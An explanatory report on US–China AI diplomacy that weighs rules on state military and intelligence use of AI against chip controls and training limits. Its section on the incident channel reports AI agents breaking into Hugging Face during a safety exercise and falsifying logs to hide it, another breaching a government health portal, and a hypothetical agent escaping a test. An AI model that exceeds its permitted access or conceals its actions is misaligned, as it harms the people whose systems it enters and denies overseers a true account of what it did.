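# Should US–China AI talks cover state use of AI, or only development and chips?

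## What is the difference between governing AI's supply and governing its use by states?

The United States and China, the world's leaders in artificial intelligence, agreed after a summit in May 2026 to hold an official dialogue about it, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). That dialogue could focus on AI's supply, which includes chips, computing power and the speed at which companies build new systems. It could also focus on AI's use by states, meaning where governments let AI into their own decisions, above all military and intelligence decisions. On 16 November 2026, Washington tightened access to advanced chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Four days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans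 involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The choice matters because negotiators have limited time, the two governments have very little trust in each other, and a deal on either subject would leave most of the danger from the other in place. If the two sides settled everything about chips, both armies could still use the AI they already own in targeting or missile warning. Strict rules on missile warning would not stop companies in both countries from racing to build systems that nobody knows how to control.

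### Four things to negotiate over

Supply controls are rules on access to the inputs of AI, chiefly advanced chips, the tools for making them, and rented computing power. Computing power, or "compute", is used both to train AI systems and to run them. The United States already imposes such controls on China unilaterally, so Beijing would be negotiating over how far Washington will loosen them. McGuire, who led AI policy toward China on President Biden's National Security Council, recalls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the diplomats China sent to the official AI dialogue in 2024 complained about chip controls.

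Pace limits slow, cap or pause the development of more capable AI systems, and they would bind both countries. They target frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence at a given time. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might keep the option of restraining AI, outlines how such a limit would work. States would prohibit any training run above a set amount of compute, track chip production so that new chips reach only monitored data centres, restrict research that would make the threshold useless, and check on each other.

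*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, argues that limiting AI capability would be better than limiting compute, but that nobody can confidently predict what a model will do before it is trained. It therefore limits compute, because the number of operations is easier to define and measure. Most proposals of this kind also foresee an end to the limits, because permanent ones would forgo much of AI's benefit. However, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that it remains unclear which conditions should end them.

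Rules on state use govern which decisions AI may inform, recommend or carry out, and with what human involvement. One example is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (Breaking Defense, 2025), by three experts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, criticizes the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan for largely sidestepping norms for military use.

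The actual talks have favoured a third subject, accidents and misuse by nonstate actors. After the May summit Bessent spoke of a protocol of best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the dialogue close to that, covering AI that helps hackers, AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build, and AI whose errors could cripple critical infrastructure. They want experts to exchange testing methods without bargaining. Unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts, known as Track II, cover similar topics, including loss of control over AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

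This approach is appealing because neither government has to give anything up to agree that terrorists should not have a tool for designing pathogens. But it only addresses other people's AI, so a government could follow every best practice on the list while delegating its own military targeting to AI.

### The decision cycle

A rule on how states use AI has to apply to a particular decision, or to part of one. States make decisions in a repeated decision cycle, in which they gather information, interpret it, choose a response and carry it out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions a machine can take over into nearly the same steps. It adds that a designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A system may therefore gather information entirely by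 itself but leave the choice of response to a person.

The military and intelligence examples below are invented. The military column follows one case, a suspected missile launcher on a coast, and each intelligence example is a separate case.

| Stage | Military example | Intelligence example |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | A drone's software picks which stretch of coast to film | Software transcribes and translates intercepted calls |
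| Interpret | Computer vision labels one vehicle in the film as a launcher | Pattern recognition links a string of payments to an arms shipment |
| Choose | A planning program ranks ways to strike the launcher | A program ranks which suspects an agency should watch |
| Act | An attack drone steers itself to the vehicle | A software agent breaks into a foreign network and copies files |

According to Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, the US and Chinese militaries already have some forms of AI, such as computer vision in targeting systems and pattern recognition in intelligence analysis.

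AI informs when it only sorts or labels material. It recommends when it gives a person options, usually in some order. It acts when it carries something out without waiting for anyone. A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends but leaves the decision to a human. Human control is the requirement that a person make a given decision, though there is no agreement on how much involvement suffices. Neither government has explained how the November pledge would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

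In the launcher example, a human colonel approves the strike, but software chose the stretch of coast, discarded most of the film, labelled one vehicle out of hundreds and put one plan at the top of the list. The colonel has two minutes to answer and may have no way to check any of this. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI), Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, warns that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war unless someone defines which decisions must stay in human hands. Accepting a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. A rule that only forbade AI to act would permit everything in this example up to the launch of the drone.

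### One chip, from factory to command post

Take a single advanced AI chip, an American design, and follow it until it affects a military decision.

Supply controls apply in full at the plants that make and package chips. The American rule of November 2026 tightened the conditions for chip foundries and for the companies that assemble and test chips, and a licence requirement can then stop the finished chip at a border. The controls miss chips smuggled into China and chips that China makes itself, which McGuire says it does partly with American chipmaking technology.

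If the chip goes to a data centre in Malaysia instead, a Chinese company can rent time on it without the chip ever entering China. This gap was large. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. The new rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world provides more than a set amount of compute to a company headquartered in China. It can also apply to chips already in place, if the data centre starts renting them to such a customer. But the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the requirement depends on who the end customer is and how much compute it gets. A Chinese online retailer and a Chinese military contractor therefore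 trigger it in the same way.

The company now trains a model, so a pace limit would apply, based only on the size of the training run. A run above the threshold would be illegal for the Chinese company and for an American one, while a run below it could go ahead. Existing models could also still be used, because the regime in *The Closing Window* permits running today's systems on the ground that they are not catastrophically dangerous. That may well be true, but a model too weak to threaten humanity can still mistake a fishing truck for a missile launcher.

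A trained model is a file. MacCarthy and Schonander write that Chinese developers publish almost all of their models, and users can download and modify a published model without its developer's knowledge. An army that has the file still needs chips to run it, but running it for one command post takes far fewer chips than training it did.

A rule on state use would apply only once a model is deployed, for example in a command-post program that ranks targets. It would cover the model whatever its size or origin. It would also cover American command posts, which supply controls do not, because export rules don't apply to a chip that goes from an American factory to a Pentagon data centre. But it would not govern anything before deployment, including how capable the next model will be and who else will have it.

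Some dangers arise only when states use AI. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) raises the possibility that an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target, or that one country's autonomous drone ship collides with another's. Either accident could happen without a frontier model, and chip licences and training caps would not help either government work out whether the other had acted deliberately.

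### Older and other ways to draw the line

Arms control specialists made this distinction long before AI. Davis (1988), in *Toward a Conceptual Framework for Operational Arms Control in Europe's Central Region*, a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon, calls limits on the size and composition of forces structural arms control, and limits on their operations and readiness operational arms control. Roughly, the first concerns what states possess and the second how they behave. The 1972 SALT I agreement was structural. It limited the United States to 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union to 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. At the same Moscow summit, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which limited behaviour. Their navies promised, among other things, not to simulate attacks on each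 other's ships, but the agreement did not limit the size or weaponry of either fleet, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes. The United States and China have their own behavioural agreement on encounters between their ships and aircraft, the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014).

Supply controls and pace limits restrict what states possess, while use rules restrict what they do. SALT I shows how limits on possession can leave gaps. It left out bombers, and because it did not count warheads, both sides could still put several on each missile. A cap on training compute has the same weakness, because better methods get more out of the same number of operations. The 2025 draft treaty therefore also restricts research on algorithms.

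The comparison with missile silos is imperfect because a silo has one purpose and AI has thousands. For that reason, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) concludes that broad bans on AI are unlikely to succeed. It also warns that a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable applications is hard to draw, which is a problem for rules on use. China has at times favoured limits on behaviour over limits on possession. Its United Nations position papers of 2016 and 2018 supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons but not on developing them, according to *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

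In *AI: What Should Be Discussed?*, Tsinghua University researchers Sun and Zhang (2024) propose another division of the official agenda, into technological safety and application security. Technological safety concerns faults in the technology, such as algorithmic bias, weaknesses in models and the risks of new models rapidly replacing old ones. Under that heading, the two sides would discuss whether AI is reliable, controllable and explainable, and what to do about the "excessive development" of generative AI and superintelligence. Application security concerns what people and states do with the technology. It covers malicious use by non-state actors, social upheaval such as unemployment, and risks between states, including the militarization of AI. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* makes a similar division when it separates technical from use-based causes of military crises.

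The two baskets in the Tsinghua proposal do not match the division between supply and use. The first includes the pace of development, at least as a topic, and the second covers military AI along with terrorists and job losses. Chips are in neither, because Sun and Zhang treat American restrictions as the issue on which the dialogue keeps stalling. Their proposal is a scholars' paper, not Beijing's position, but it explicitly puts state use on the agenda.

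### What "only" assumes

Asking whether talks should cover state use or only development and chips assumes that one subject would crowd out the other. People who work on these talks disagree about whether it would.

Some treat the subjects as competing for limited effort. CNAS's analysts call military AI "the most tractable issue", since both governments want to avoid unintended escalation even as their companies compete for markets. McGuire expects little from rules on use. He calls the nuclear pledge "likely a class of one" because he sees no other military capability where Washington and Beijing would willingly forgo the advantages of AI. The two judgements are hard to reconcile, though they partly concern different things. CNAS's analysts have in mind talks on accidents, norms and standards, which would require much less than keeping AI out of a weapon.

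Governing supply and governing use can also complement each other. Davis argued that negotiators should design structural and operational measures together because the net effect of each depends on the other. He feared that Moscow might benefit politically from operational agreements that never addressed its larger army. An American sceptic could raise the same concern today about a Chinese promise of human control, and a Chinese sceptic could raise it about an American promise that leaves the American lead in chips intact. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a technical version of the argument, proposing to monitor compute as a way to enforce limits on military AI. The proposal relies on the hypothesis that compute tracks risk more closely in military systems than in AI generally, which the paper leaves for research to confirm.

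Negotiators could also take the subjects one after the other, but proposals differ on the order. McGuire wants the United States to tighten chip controls first and widen its lead, which he puts at eight months, to eighteen or twenty-four months. Washington would negotiate limits once Beijing has reason to fear falling behind. He would use chips as leverage but keep them out of the negotiations. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical exchange first and would leave red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Davis faced the same question of order in 1988. He did not think readiness limits were an adequate endpoint, but he wrote that holding back useful ones until the sides had agreed on everything else "would seem foolish".

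## What have the United States and China agreed about AI so far?

Washington and Beijing have followed none of these sequences. Their leaders have twice agreed on a rule for how states use AI, in Lima in 2024 and reportedly in Shenzhen in 2026, each time in a sentence or two. The officials who meet between summits have worked mostly on accidents and on misuse by others. China has repeatedly complained about chips, but the two governments have reached no agreement on chips or on the pace of development.

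| Meeting | Outcome on AI | Subject | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | A plan for government talks | Risk in general | Both governments |
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Misuse (US side), supply (Chinese side) | Both governments |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Use | Both governments |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A plan for an official dialogue | Risk and misuse | Both governments |
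| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue and an incident channel | Incidents | Both governments |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions | Use | Bessent |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Unknown | Trump |

### Biden and Xi, 2023 to 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI, but they did not specify which risks. They also agreed to resume high-level military contacts, which Beijing had cut off in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

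Officials held the AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. By the two governments' accounts, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. The talks probably did not touch on nuclear decisions, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

No second round followed. The chip dispute is the most likely reason, based on McGuire's memory of the Chinese complaints and Sun and Zhang's account of where the dialogue stalled. The American election cannot have helped either, because by the autumn neither side knew who would lead the American side in January.

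Biden and Xi nevertheless reached an agreement at their last meeting, held on 16 November 2024 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House wrote that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never made this statement before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), and Asia Financial reported that the official Chinese summary of the meeting echoed it. This is the firmest rule on state use in the record, because both governments included it in their own accounts of the meeting.

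It is also very narrow. It covers the choice to use nuclear weapons but not the earlier stages of the decision cycle, so a president could keep full control of that choice while relying on software to detect incoming missiles. A second sentence in the White House text covered military AI as a whole, but it was only a call for the two countries to consider the risks and develop the technology in a "prudent and responsible manner", a standard that either government could probably claim to have met.

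The timing made the Lima statement more surprising. Washington had spent months pressing a reluctant Beijing to talk about nuclear arms, and official talks had briefly resumed and then stalled. Xi also attacked American technology controls in his opening remarks in Lima, calling them "small yard, high fences". The two leaders still agreed on the sentence about nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it an important first step, but the two governments did not take a second before Biden left office two months later.

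### The dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term in Busan, South Korea, in autumn 2025. They discussed tariffs, soybeans, the war in Ukraine and nuclear testing, according to TAG24's *China issues official response to Trump's meeting with Xi*, which reported no outcome on AI.

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. When Bessent announced the safety protocol, he said the two countries could have "wholesome" talks because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). By that reasoning, Washington's willingness to talk about safety depends on staying ahead, which is one reason it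 keeps its chip controls.

The dialogue first met in September, as part of trade negotiations. Between 20 and 23 September, Chinese and US economic teams met in New York and Washington to prepare for Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the trade talks, would also lead the AI dialogue and had already held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry had mentioned this session on 24 September, as CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported, a day before the White House announced the dialogue. The White House called the round planned for November the "next exchange", which fits the Chinese version, though some accounts, including Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, call it the inaugural round.

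Neither He nor Bessent oversees his country's military. At the summit, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but they announced this separately from the AI dialogue. The published terms don't explicitly assign anyone in either process to discuss how militaries use AI.

The two governments described the September terms in almost the same words. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". A Chinese version appears in a photo caption in Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China–US AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026). In translation, it describes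 a China–US AI dialogue for exchanges on AI-related risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Both versions give the same month for the next round, and neither limits chips, training or weapons.

The White House said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI). Asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but it continued to say "artificial intelligence". The two leaders also described their positions on substance differently. Before the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, as reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to manage AI and to keep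 its development "always under human control".

The dispute over a name is trivial, but it is a reason to be careful with later announcements, because the White House reported an agreement where Beijing says it was only being polite.

### What the incident channel is for

Some observers have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

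Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. Such break-ins have already happened outside China. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

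Triolo also said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot warn the other about incidents it does not know about. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to be major damage, whether physical or economic. One example would be an AI system that launches a cyberattack by accident and forces a hospital to close.

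His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks with AI. She argues that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident of either kind if it affects nuclear command and control. So the channel could matter for state use of AI, but only after an incident.

The channel would also work worst in those cases. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital network. Washington could report this with some embarrassment. But if the agent belonged to an American intelligence agency, reporting the break-in would mean admitting to espionage. Triolo argues more generally that the channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

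Each side has given some idea of what it wants from the dialogue. In September, Bessent mentioned protocols for responding to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Safak. A Chinese list appears in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post about the November agenda by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The post proposes that the two sides first define a "major risk" and decide which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a government must report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if it fails to. The last item is wider participation, so that China takes full part in AI discussions and more countries have a voice.

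Both lists include runaway AI, and neither includes a government's own military use of AI. The Chinese list is more ambitious than it first appears, because consequences for failing to report would make reporting through the hotline an obligation. McGuire told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, although he thought the dialogue could still serve as a confidence-building measure.

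### Shenzhen

On 10 November 2026, nine days before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the same passage.

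Before the Shenzhen summit, the American description of the dialogue already included human judgment, but as a practice for the two countries to compare. Bessent was also talking about AI in general at that point. On CNBC on 20 November, the day after the summit, he described an agreement between the two presidents about military decisions.

Reuters quoted Bessent describing it in three different ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then immediately added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every military decision SI makes, but the last covers only the launch of major operations, so it would leave out a single drone strike or anything that software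 decided once an operation was under way. Bessent did not explain what a person would have to do to count as involved.

Xinhua, the state news agency, published the Chinese account on the day of the meeting. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) translates Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Rediff (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying "security risks" instead. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the second translation is not evidence that Xi meant military risks. The foreign ministry's report likewise mentioned human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz.

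The two accounts differ in almost every part. Bessent described an agreement between the two presidents about military action. Xinhua reported what Xi said the two countries should do about AI as a whole, and the pledge it attributed to both sides was for greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent's standard was human involvement, while Xi's was human control, and a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. The Chinese wording therefore sounds stricter and covers more, but it applies to no decision in particular.

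Xi's phrase in Shenzhen also closely repeated what he had said about the development of AI at the White House in September. Nobody claimed then that he was making a military commitment, so the repetition is weak evidence that he made one in Shenzhen.

The agreement on military decisions appeared in no written statement released after the talks, VOA reported on 24 November. Trump, Xi and Russia's president Vladimir Putin did issue a written joint declaration the same day, reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

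Bessent's interview is therefore the only public evidence that Trump and Xi agreed anything about military AI in Shenzhen. He sat beside Trump as the meeting opened, so he was in a position to know. His claim is also plausible, because China had already accepted in Lima that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and "AI under human control", taken literally, would cover armies. But American officials could easily have described a general phrase from Xi as a military agreement, much as they described Beijing's politeness about "super intelligence" as agreement on the name. Until Beijing confirms the pledge, it is best treated as an American report of a conversation.

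Bessent presented limits on military AI with China as no setback for the United States in the technology race. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that, when CNBC asked him how Washington could agree to such limits and still win, he called these "two very different" matters and insisted that the United States must stay ahead. His department's dispute with Beijing over chips continued, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had both opposed the new American restrictions of 16 November.

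Trump's own descriptions were broader and vaguer. At the White House on 20 November he said that "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", and that the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". He gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by National Public Radio. The day before, he told NBC that both sides favoured at least minimal limits but, when asked what "minimal" meant, said they had not discussed definitions, the Hong Kong news site HK01 reported. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

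None of these remarks concerns military decisions. "Guardrails" might mean tests before release, a limit on training, a rule for armies or all three, so it is unclear from the word whether the talks are heading toward development or use. The word does mark a change in Trump's position, because in September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails.

### The November round and Miami

The next session of the dialogue was due by the end of November. On 21 November, the Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it under the trade mechanism, partly in person and partly online. UDN said they were still working out the agenda and who would attend. On 24 November, Caixin also described the session as upcoming. As of that date, the public record contained only one completed session, held in September.

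In the same *Caixin* article, the author Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before they release a system. This would move the dialogue closer to AI development and fit Bessent's interest in testing, but it would not put military use on the agenda.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could use that meeting to put the military pledge or the guardrails into writing, though neither government had announced a plan to do so by late November. Their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, it could end if those talks break down.

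## Where do the two states already use AI in military and intelligence decisions?

The pledge that Bessent described in November would apply to militaries that already use AI. The public record on the United States covers systems in everyday use, including in combat, while the record on China consists mostly of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has asked companies to build and what Chinese defence experts have written in journals. This difference comes partly from how the two militaries actually use AI and partly from Chinese secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributes.

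In their annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026, US intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and warned that AI had already influenced targeting in recent conflicts, according to The Cipher Brief (2026), a national security news site.

### Maven, from drone video to strike order

The best-documented system on either side is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, when its drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. The fullest public account is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, though some of it relies on Palantir's documentation and demonstrations.

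Maven covers most of the decision cycle in one program. It puts data feeds on a single map, and the version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. Computer vision finds possible targets in live video and marks them with a yellow box, and people check the labels. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit a target, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says this whole process used to take eight or nine separate systems.

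Maven later added large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks, and Claude went on to power Maven's language features. These let users ask questions about the data in plain English. A former Maven technology chief says the models also find patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. An anonymous official says they increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

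The evidence for savings in staff is somewhat better. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 and is widely considered the most efficient in American history. The comparison favors the corps, which was working in an exercise rather than a war. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the ultimate goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour.

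In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but planners may well have prepared many of the targets beforehand, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent considering each one. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is more worrying, because it leaves 3.6 seconds for each decision and a rule requiring only human involvement would allow it. These figures don't measure how often the software was right.

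The Pentagon intends to expand its use of AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed its AI Acceleration Strategy on 9 January 2026. According to The Cipher Brief's summary, the strategy declared that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly. In March, Hegseth's deputy ordered that Maven become a permanent budgeted programme and wrote that "AI-enabled decisionmaking" should be the cornerstone of how the services connect their sensors and commanders. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, from which CSIS infers about 80,000 users about a year later.

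### What the PLA has asked for

Chinese doctrine describes three overlapping phases of military modernization: mechanization (machinery), informatization (networks and data) and "intelligentization" (AI and related technology). In 2017, Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) points out that the PLA has published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war and deliberately keeps the definition vague. The general idea is to paralyse an opponent by striking its sensors, communications and command posts, using AI to help find the weak points.

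The PLA's public orders to industry are more specific. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, which are notices inviting companies to bid, from 2023 and 2024. The requests cover the whole decision cycle:

- For gathering, the PLA wanted software that crawls news and social media to predict unrest and political tension, and programs that translate Ukrainian.
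- For interpreting, it wanted to combine sonar, radar, satellite images and video so as to recognize and track ships, submarines and satellites.
- For choosing, it wanted decision-support systems, including one to help commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events".
- For acting, it wanted a system that would control more than 80 airborne assets at once from over 200 miles away.

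Most of the targeting requests concern finding, locating and tracking objects, and not the selection of a weapon, which Maven already assists.

Many armies buy decision-support systems to cope with too much data, but the PLA also sees them as a remedy for weak decision-making among its officers. This could undermine human control in practice, since an officer will probably hesitate to overrule software that his superiors bought because they doubted his judgement.

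The requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants, but not of what its units have. Probasco and colleagues say that a request does not show whether anyone delivered a working system or whether the PLA adopted it. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests prototypes. The collection also leaves out everything classified.

The evidence is somewhat stronger for DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose AI models anyone can download. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that called for tools built on its models. Companies, mostly private, had already won contracts, and some pilots were under way. According to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, one unit asked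 in August 2025 for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

PLA researchers like DeepSeek partly because they believe it can run on weaker, Chinese-made chips and on small platforms such as drones, where it would keep working after an enemy jammed the connection. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* comes closest to reporting regular use. It relays the CSET researchers' finding that PLA officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields and model enemy behaviour. These uses help the PLA prepare for decisions in war, but they fall far short of how the US used Maven in Iran.

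### What Chinese experts doubt

Chinese military researchers have published serious criticisms of these tools. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy judged that a DeepSeek model compact enough for small autonomous platforms reasons less deeply and sometimes produces unstable or high-risk output, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The Jamestown Foundation cites other evaluations in which researchers criticized uneven response times and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Some analysts also feared that nobody could reconstruct how a model reached a decision to kill.

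Chinese specialists had doubts about military AI before DeepSeek. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI published from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, and most of the rest came from the defence industry and universities. The writers worried that AI they could not explain, predict or control might start or escalate wars, or attack civilians and their own troops. They also complained of poor military data, missing standards and unreliable communications, and pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

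The articles are limited as evidence because they predate the spread of chatbots and many of their authors would not have known about secret programmes. However, criticizing the PLA in print can hurt a Chinese career, so the published doubts probably understate the private ones. Each side was also apparently comparing its own problems with the other's plans, since many of the authors thought the PLA was behind while some American experts were warning that China had overtaken the United States.

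These criticisms closely resemble the Pentagon's own concerns about unreliable systems. If the talks covered testing standards for military AI, a Chinese negotiator would be discussing a problem that PLA researchers already acknowledge, and would not first have to accept the American account of it.

### Hacking and secret intelligence

Intelligence agencies publish much less than armies. The best report concerns the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American military networks. In August 2026, Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, summarizing reporting by the New York Times, described NSA tests of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The agency was using it to probe American military networks and search for weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Further tests would show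 whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks.

Officials described all of this as experimental, and the report does not establish that the NSA has used Mythos in a real break-in. But exploiting a flaw takes little further work once it is found, and the same model can help with both.

The Chinese evidence again comes from procurement requests. McFaul and Bresnick report that in March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Other requests sought a deepfake system that would draw on material in at least ten languages, and tools to map social networks and track how opinion spreads through them. Chinese police are testing DeepSeek to analyse surveillance video, though they mostly use it to draft documents.

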